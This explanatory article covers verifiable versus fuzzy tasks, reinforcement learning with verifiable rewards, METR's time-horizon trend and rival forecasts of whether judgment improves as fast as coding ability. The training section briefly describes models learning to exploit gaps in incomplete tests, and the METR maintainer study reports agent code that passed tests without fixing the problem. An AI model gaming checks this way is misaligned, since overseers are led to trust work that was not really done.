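# From verifiable tasks to long, fuzzy ones: rival accounts of how language-model capabilities will develop

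## What makes a task verifiable, and why does it matter for training?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time, picking each according to how likely it is to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since late 2024, language models have improved fastest at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work. AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether these gains will carry over to long jobs that require judgment, such as running a research group. Much of that disagreement stems from how developers train the models and what they can grade.

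The models at issue are mostly agents, language models that act in steps with tools until they have finished a task. For example, an agent might run some code, read the error message, edit the code and run it again. Researchers compare tasks by task length, the time a skilled person would need, regardless of how long the model takes. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, based its best-known measure, the time horizon, on this idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes about half the time.

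### What a check has to do

A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check automatically, quickly, cheaply and completely. Code with good tests is the standard example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists others, including formal proofs, factual questions whose answers can be looked up in a database, and games that end in a win or a loss. A fuzzy task is one whose success is ill-defined, slow to show or a matter of expert judgment. Choosing a research direction usually fits all three descriptions. Many tasks fall in between because they meet most of the requirements for a good check but not all of them.

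For a task to be verifiable, people who look at a result have to agree on whether it is good. They often disagree about the tone of a paragraph. Two competent editors can differ over whether a letter of condolence is too stiff, and no further fact will settle it.

The speed of verification is a separate problem. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a few seconds, and the criteria for success are reasonably clear, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

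A task's value for training depends on how easily its answers can be checked. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives an example from chemistry. Whether a certain reaction pathway yields a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find it. Toner was correcting a common belief of the time, that the new "reasoning" models would do well wherever answers are clearly right or wrong. By contrast, a poem that must fit fixed constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether it meets them.

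The requirement that programming tasks most often miss is completeness, which means that the check covers everything people want from the result. Software tests may cover only part of it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged). Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, and some did not fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their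 work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about any fixed limit on the models.

Wei's list is similar but adds that the check should ideally rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. He derives from the list what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made much the same point in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" something, which requires that it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

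People can make some tasks easier to verify. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has written the answer key, and as Wei notes, a programming problem becomes quick to mark once someone has written enough test cases. A developer who wants to train a model on a new kind of task can therefore do this kind of work beforehand, though it would not help much with the diet.

### Long tasks and fuzzy tasks

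A task's length and its fuzziness vary separately, but they are easy to confuse because the long tasks in most people's jobs are also the vague ones.

| | Verifiable | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Fixing a small bug that has tests | Getting the tone of a paragraph right |
| Long | Finding a proof that takes months and that a computer can check | Choosing a research direction for a year, and revising it as results come in |

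The human-written fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, which gives an idea of the top left corner. (They belong in that corner only as far as the tests capture what a maintainer wants.)

An example from the bottom left corner came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis after months of work with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof of the original hypothesis since 1859. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no version for human readers. The Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. People still had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches what mathematicians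 mean by the hypothesis, but that is a small job compared with reading the proof.

Nothing like this exists for the bottom right corner, where tasks are both long and hard to verify. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) sums up a common view among researchers that even peer review often can't tell how much an idea will matter, and that this only becomes clear with time. Work inside AI companies can be hard to judge too. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), machine-learning research there typically needs either expensive experiments to evaluate it or a fair amount of taste to come up with the idea and interpret the results. A model that can work for months towards a goal with good tests has shown that it can handle long tasks, but not that it can handle hard-to-verify ones, which most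 of the dispute is about.

### How the training works

Developers build a model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. During pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. Pretraining needs no grader because the text supplies the answer. But it is a form of imitation, and Toner observes that it tends towards recreating human-level performance.

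Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards results. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model tries many solutions, and the training makes those that pass an automatic check more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, where a correct answer earned a fixed reward and anything else earned zero. One widely used version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), goes like this for a single problem:

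1. The model writes several separate solutions, say eight. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A checker marks each solution 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two pass.
3. The training program computes the mean reward, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the marks differ from one another. For pass-or-fail marks it is the square root of the share that passed times the share that failed: √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
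4. Each solution gets a weight, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.
5. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the passing solutions become more likely and those in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to the weights. Then it moves on to other problems and repeats the whole thing.

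A correct solution gets more weight when fewer solutions pass. If only one solution had passed, its weight would have been about +2.65. Every token in a solution gets the same weight, so training reinforces a lucky guess as much as a sound argument, and it makes a good idea in a failed attempt less likely along with the rest of that attempt.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight pass, the model learns nothing from the problem, because every reward equals the mean and so every weight is zero. Bay and Yearick call such a group of attempts silent (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). They give its probability as *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G, where *p* is the model's chance of solving the problem and *G* is the number of attempts. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are silent. If it solves the problem 1% of the time,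 92% are. Across Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

Two methods partly address this. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that discards groups in which every attempt gets the same score and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it steers training towards problems of middling difficulty, and instead gives harder problems more attempts. Neither method helps with problems the model never solves.

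Partial credit might reveal progress that pass/fail grading misses. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models released over three years the same task of reproducing an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Under pass/fail grading, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. The earliest attempts were so far off that even the checklist would have barely distinguished between them, and the post concludes that a task can look unverifiable because models are still too weak to produce anything worth grading. This is one code-heavy task with a known right answer, so the result is only suggestive about research taste.

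RLVR strengthens what a model already manages some of the time, so researchers disagree about whether it adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. In several studies, the original model closes much of the gap with the RLVR-trained one when both get the same number of tries. Other studies report that longer training led to solutions the original model did not reach, however often it was sampled.

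Training on verifiable tasks can raise a model's scores greatly. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, using 16 attempts per question. A program compared final answers in mathematics with known answers and ran code against test cases. No one graded the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

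That run also shows why a check has to be fast and cheap. It had 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million in total. At five minutes per attempt, a person would need more than 200 working years to mark them all. Even within programming, Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on larger software-engineering tasks because evaluating them took too long, and the model improved little on those tasks.

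An incomplete check causes a different problem, because training favours whatever passes, including solutions that exploit a gap in the tests. More training gives the model more chances to find such a gap. For this reason, Guo and colleagues didn't use reward models in their reasoning training. Reward models predict human ratings and can score answers that no automatic check can. The researchers thought dependable rewards were hard to construct for writing, and for tasks without a reliable signal they used human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

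A good check remains useful after training. An agent with a test suite can run it, see what failed and try again, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Redwood Research considers this a large part of why agents do so well on long software tasks that are easy to verify. A high score on such tasks therefore reflects both what the model learned in training and how much the tests help it while it works.

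### Toner's two questions

Toner argued in 2025 that where this leads depends on two open questions. The first is where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems. The second is how much better performance in the graded areas will improve performance on other tasks.

There was already some evidence of spillover. Models trained mostly on mathematics and code had learned to notice a mistake, back up and try again, and to break a problem into parts, which ought to be useful almost anywhere. But it is often hard to say which of the two questions a success bears on. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks made for the purpose. Toner couldn't tell from outside the company whether OpenAI had found a way to grade web research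 at scale, or whether a model with so much practice at mathematics and code needed only a little training to pick up something new.

She thought rapid progress would continue only if at least one of the questions turned out well for the developers. She guessed that they would learn to grade some further domains automatically, covering a small share of what people want from AI, and that the spillover would then be strong enough for small, hand-picked sets of examples to train models on the rest. She was unsure how small these sets could be. One set might be enough for "be a personal assistant", or developers might need separate ones for booking a flight and scheduling a meeting.

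## How fast are models improving on long verifiable tasks?

Developers can already grade a lot of long software work automatically, so software gives the clearest view of how fast models improve when the training signal is good. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. People often cite METR's chart of horizons against release dates in arguments about long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through long work, planning and correcting course without help. How much we can conclude from the chart depends on how METR makes it.

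### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues adapted the method from psychometrics, the statistics of human testing. It works like this:

1. METR collects tasks that have clear instructions and an automatic scorer. The original suite had 170. Of these, 66 were single steps that take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were software tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven were machine-learning problems rated at eight hours each.
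2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, for example.
3. Agents try the same tasks, about eight times each. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.
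4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. It uses the logarithm of the length, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon.

Two numbers fix the curve for each model: *h*, the 50% horizon, and *b*, the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

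*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, this comes to one half whatever the slope. Solving for *t* gives the task length for any other success rate:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope *b* of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 10 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6), or about 0.99 hours. The model completes half of ten-hour tasks, but tasks have to be about one hour long for it to complete 80% of them. The same curve gives a 90% horizon of about 15 minutes and a 30% chance of success on a 40-hour task. A steeper slope brings the horizons closer together, so with *b* = 0.9 the 80% horizon would be about 2.1 hours.

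The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually take a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times are for someone competent but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters with a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the code's maintainers did, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon could therefore correspond to an hour or so of work for someone who knows the code well.

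Much of a model's apparent unreliability at a given task length comes from differences between tasks, some of which it can do and some of which it can't. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's public data. In 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt ended the same way, whereas a curve based on length alone would predict about 60%.

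### The trend from March 2025 to November 2026

The March 2025 paper covered 12 leading models released since 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest, and 110 minutes for o3, the newest in the paper's current version. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

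Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) both wrongly give the doubling time in the original chart as four months. They may have confused it with the rate METR later measured for models released since 2023, which is close to four months. The error hides the speed-up, because a reader who believes the chart always showed four months will see almost no change in the newest figures.

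Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only two. o1 was much better at noticing a mistake and trying something else, which helps when a task has a good test suite. Both models still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given.

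The paper also rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. All of these tasks could be scored automatically, so even the messiest were much less fuzzy than choosing a research direction.

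By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite. In January, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks and increased the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, as it had been on the old suite with models up to late 2025. The new suite showed faster growth for recent models, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (165 on the old suite) and 89 days since 2024 (109 on the old suite).

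The enlarged suite was adequate for only a few months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update came on November 20, 2026, with tasks far longer than any in the earlier suites. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that the best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among them, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, as Faisal reports. (The update also covered work that calls for judgment, where the models fell short of people.)

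The differences are easier to see as growth per year:

| Measurement | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 suite | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 suite | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 suite | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | latest trend | about 110 days | 10-fold |

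The November doubling time is about half the original seven months. It lies between the two January figures for recent models, 89 and 131 days, so there is no clear sign in these measurements that growth sped up again or slowed down during 2026.

### Which numbers survive scrutiny

The chart is weakest at its top end, where there are few tasks and METR often had to guess how long they take. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite had measured human times, and METR estimated the other 26. Measuring these times is expensive because timing each person on a 20-hour task means paying for 20 hours of skilled work that may end in failure.

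In March 2026 METR published a review of how much such problems could change its results. It estimated that one person's completion time is within a factor of three of a task's "true" length about 80% of the time, and that an expert's guess is within a factor of four equally often. The tasks ranked longest are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length, so a model that solves them gets credit for too many hours. Correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

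The measured horizon also depends on the choice of curve. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record was now strictly better. This happened because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. The flatter curve also crosses 80% at a shorter length, so the 80% horizon nearly doubled in the altered data, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

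A handful of tasks can change a horizon estimate just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems about making something run better or faster, a kind of task at which Opus 4.6 was generally strong. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, whose answers the model might otherwise have learned. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

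Most of these errors affect the doubling time less. If every task in the suite really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's estimated horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues wrote in the original paper that an easy or hard batch of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together, so they trusted the slope of the trend more than any one model's estimated horizon.

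*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports METR's estimate of the doubling time. When the reanalysis accounted for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own correction for overestimated tasks lowers them, so it's unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

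Errors that grow or shrink with task length can distort the estimated doubling time. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to 32 hours in 18 months. That is five doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If the tasks rated at 32 hours really take 16, there were only four doublings, or one every 4.5 months. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though the public data can't settle whether it did. Stronger people would finish faster, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and the growth look slower.

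The January suite showed that changing the tasks can also change the slope of the trend. When METR re-tested older models, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes account for the drop in the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131. The two suites share 155 tasks, so their agreement over the longer period is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent suites would be. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another reanalysis of the same public data, warns against treating them as independent replications for this reason.

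A doubling of the time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

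This damages the trend less than one would expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into hours. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. They don't dispute the exponential growth in the chart, but suggest that METR may have been plotting a good measure of ability at software tasks and calling it a length of time.

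The labels matter more as the tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian used data that stop at 30 hours, and they see no reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length, somewhere between a week and a month, would make horizons rise sharply with little change in the models, while a stretch where it rises steeply would make progress appear to stall. The long tasks in the November update fall in this range.

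Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, doubts that length will remain a meaningful measure for very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she argues that a one-hour debugging job can't usefully be split among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to split, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always should be split. She suspects that most big software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that can reliably do two-week tasks might be able to keep a project of any size going, with some copies planning and others doing the pieces. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months.

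To keep such cases out of its measure, METR requires each task to be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But this rule gets harder to apply as tasks get longer, and one of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead.

Task length predicts difficulty less reliably outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried to extend its method to questions about videos, the time humans took had little to do with whether a model succeeded, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR reports similar exponential trends in several other domains, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Horizons may also be different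 for real jobs inside software companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that extrapolations of METR's chart far exceed the horizons OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

### How forecasts from the trend have fared

In the first forecast, published with the chart, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one month, which they took to be 167 hours of work, and predicted that models would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That now looks late. Going from 40 hours, a work week, to 167 takes about two more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would get there around the middle of 2027. Even at the original seven months per doubling, they would get there in early 2028.

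An error in the measured horizon has little effect on a calculation like this. If the true horizon in November 2026 was lower by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date would be only about four months later, the time models would take to make up the difference at the current rate. A change in the growth rate would matter much more, and we can't predict one from the chart.

People who expected a sudden jump in 2025 were too optimistic. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written that August by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), revisits an argument he had found fairly convincing, that AI companies were about to spend far more on reinforcement learning and that this might take models to an eight-hour horizon by that summer, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. GPT-5 had just come out at a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that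 the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was maybe 50% faster than before, but the large increases in training had not produced a jump. Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months later.

Cotra's first forecast for 2026 erred in the other direction. On January 14, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 by the end of the year. Cotra allowed that growth might have sped up, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

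Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the number literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that, of the 19 software-engineering tasks in METR's suite rated above eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. On March 5, she wrote that her forecast for the end of the year was already much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours on software tasks like those in the suite.

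The November figure of about a work week lies between her two forecasts. It is well above her January median and close to the top of the range she had thought likely, but well below 100 hours, with little of the year left. The comparison is rough because the November suite included more open-ended tasks than the one she had in mind. Part of the explanation may be that the February measurement was somewhat high. Going from five hours to 12 took two and a half months, while going from 12 to about 40 took most of the rest of the year. If Opus 4.6 was really at seven or nine hours, as in some of METR's checks, the growth looks much more even. Going from five hours to 40 is three doublings in roughly a year, or one every four months, which agrees well with METR's new trend.

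Cotra's forecasts offer lessons in how to use the chart. Her January forecast missed because she gave too much weight to the seven-month trend and too little to the faster trend since 2023 or 2024, which already had decent evidence behind it. Her March forecast started from a single noisy point at the edge of what the suite could measure.

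## What are the rival accounts of where these gains lead?

Time horizons on verifiable tasks have lately been growing about tenfold a year, and forecasters disagree about what is happening to fuzzy tasks in the meantime. Most of their views come close to one of five accounts, or combine several. A little algebra makes the differences easier to see. Let *V*(*t*) be the best models' horizon on verifiable tasks at time *t*. Let *F*(*t*) be their horizon on fuzzy tasks, meaning the task length at which experts would accept a model's work half the time. If *V* doubles every *d* months, then

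*V*(*t*) = *V*(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

*V* is about 40 hours and *d* is about 3.6 months, according to METR's November figures. *F* is much harder to measure because experts have to judge every attempt, and it may differ a lot from one fuzzy skill to another. None of the forecasters below uses these formulas, so matching them to the accounts takes some interpretation.

### Does judgment follow the same curve?

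Under the broad transfer account, fuzzy abilities are on the same path as verifiable ones, only further back:

*F*(*t*) = *V*(*t* − *L*)

While *V* doubles at a steady rate, it stays 2^(*L*/*d*) times *F*, where *L* is the delay and *d* is the doubling time. With a delay of 18 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, *V* is 32 times *F*. A model that can handle 40 hours of programming could then handle about 75 minutes of fuzzy work, and models would reach 40 hours of fuzzy work 18 months later.

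If growth speeds up, a fixed delay makes *V* a larger multiple of *F*. At the old doubling time of seven months, the same 18-month delay made *V* only about six times *F*. So the multiple could have grown a good deal since 2024 without being evidence against broad transfer, as long as the delay in months stayed the same.

Anthropic comes close to this account in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how far AI has begun to automate its own development. They write that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. They also think research taste, the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust, might be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire. They compare it to explaining why a joke is funny,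 which models also used to be bad at.

The blogger Scott Alexander has a similar impression. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he writes that harder-to-measure qualities, such as a model's awareness of its situation, seem to be improving about as fast as time horizons. He presents this as a subjective feeling.

Favaro and Clark are less certain than their remark about the curve suggests. They say it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose good problems. In one of their three scenarios, progress stalls, possibly because more computing power and data can't produce that judgment. They think this scenario is unlikely and include it for completeness.

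The philosopher Toby Ord replied the same month that non-verifiable tasks follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. This is one version of the partial transfer account, and a simple formula for it is

*F*(*t*) = *C* × *V*(*t*) / (*V*(*t*) + *M*)

*C* is the ceiling, the longest fuzzy horizon that this way of building models can reach. *M* is the value of *V* at which *F* reaches half of *C*. While *V* is far below *M*, *F* is roughly *V* × *C*/*M*, so it grows in proportion to *V*, and the curve bends only as *V* gets close to *M*. Anthropic reports that it has "not yet seen that curve bend", but we would also see no bend if models were still well below a ceiling. Past growth can't settle the dispute until the curve bends or *V* has risen so far that it should have bent.

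Anthropic counts a programming problem as open-ended when it has no clear specification and the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. In the company's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took skill, and nobody had told Claude how to do it, but anyone could check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. The task was vaguely described but mostly verifiable, so success at it is weak evidence of how well Claude can choose a research direction.

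The other version of partial transfer has no ceiling, only slower growth:

*F*(*t*) = *k* × *V*(*t*)^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1

*F* now doubles every *d*/*a* months. If *a* is one half, *V* has to quadruple for *F* to double, and the ratio of *V* to *F* rises as long as *V* grows.

Ryan Greenblatt's view is close to this. Writing for Redwood Research in March 2026, he said that models had quite bad taste and judgment in many domains, mostly those where reinforcement learning is difficult, and he thought both were improving "substantially slower" than general agentic skills. His tentative explanation is that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the domain itself, and transfers poorly between domains. He guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If *F* grew only at the pace of pretraining, *a* would be between a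 third and a half, and at METR's latest rate *F* would double every seven to 11 months. Greenblatt doesn't make this conversion, and he thought pretraining might go unusually fast in 2026.

He also says that *V* varies across tasks. He estimated that horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's suite, and possibly more than 100 times longer. For typical internal tasks at AI companies, he thought they were a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. Together these estimates imply a gap of 40 to 60 times between two kinds of technical work, neither of which is very fuzzy. Greenblatt suspects that the biggest drop comes between tasks an agent can check for itself as it works and tasks that only the developer can check during training. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller to him.

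He observed that the two- or threefold gap for internal company tasks did not seem to be growing rapidly, which fits poorly with partial transfer. If those tasks call for more judgment than METR's, and judgment improves much more slowly, the gap should have been widening.

### Confinement, and training one domain at a time

Under the confinement account, *F* barely moves however large *V* becomes:

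*F*(*t*) ≈ *F*(0)

Thane Ruthenis stated this view forcefully in *A Bear Case* (2025), predicting that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis allows that longer reasoning or feedback from other AI models may help somewhat with soft subjects, but expects a gain of fixed size. In the formula, this gain would multiply *F*(0) once, and *F* would then be flat again.

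Ruthenis reasons that a model learns to solve only the problems whose solutions were in its training data, and others very close to them. A model may therefore be able to do only one of two similar tasks, even when any person who can do one can do the other. On this view, models seem more general than they are, partly because people have a poor idea of what is in the training data, and partly because people pick out the good ideas in a model's output and read sense into the rest.

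In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis wrote in early 2025 that models were still about as bad at staying on course through long tasks as they had been at the time of GPT-3.5. That claim no longer holds, at least for software, where agents now finish a week's worth of work. The confinement account doesn't depend on it, though, because agents could learn to stay on course in programming and nowhere else.

Ruthenis did not expect models to "solve" mathematics, but warned that if they did, the consequences would be impossible to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions. Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so models may no longer be far from doing this.

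A later essay with much the same view of language models, *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* (2025), argues that models could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent, because they remember far more theorems and tricks than any person and can consider more of them at once. A model could then use recall to solve problems that a human could solve only by inventing something. Recall wouldn't be enough to found a new field, as the inventors of information theory did. No number of machine-made proofs would refute this version of confinement, so it is harder to test than the one in *A Bear Case*. The essay imagines a model that still gets 9.9 − 9.11 wrong even though it completes, half the time, tasks of a familiar kind that would take a person a thousand years.

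Even if nothing transfers, developers can try to turn fuzzy domains into trainable ones. That is the domain-by-domain account, in which each fuzzy domain *i* has its own horizon:

*F*ᵢ(*t*) ≈ *F*ᵢ(0) before *T*ᵢ, with a steep rise towards *V* afterwards

*T*ᵢ is the date at which developers have a usable training signal for the domain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI companies already work like this. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the effort to earlier expert systems, for which specialists put their thinking into code. Companies now pay doctors, PhDs and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked examples.

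Patel also infers that the companies don't expect models to pick up new skills on the job soon. If they did, they would have little reason to train models in advance to make a consultant's slides. He admits it might still be more efficient to teach a common skill once, during training, than again for every customer.

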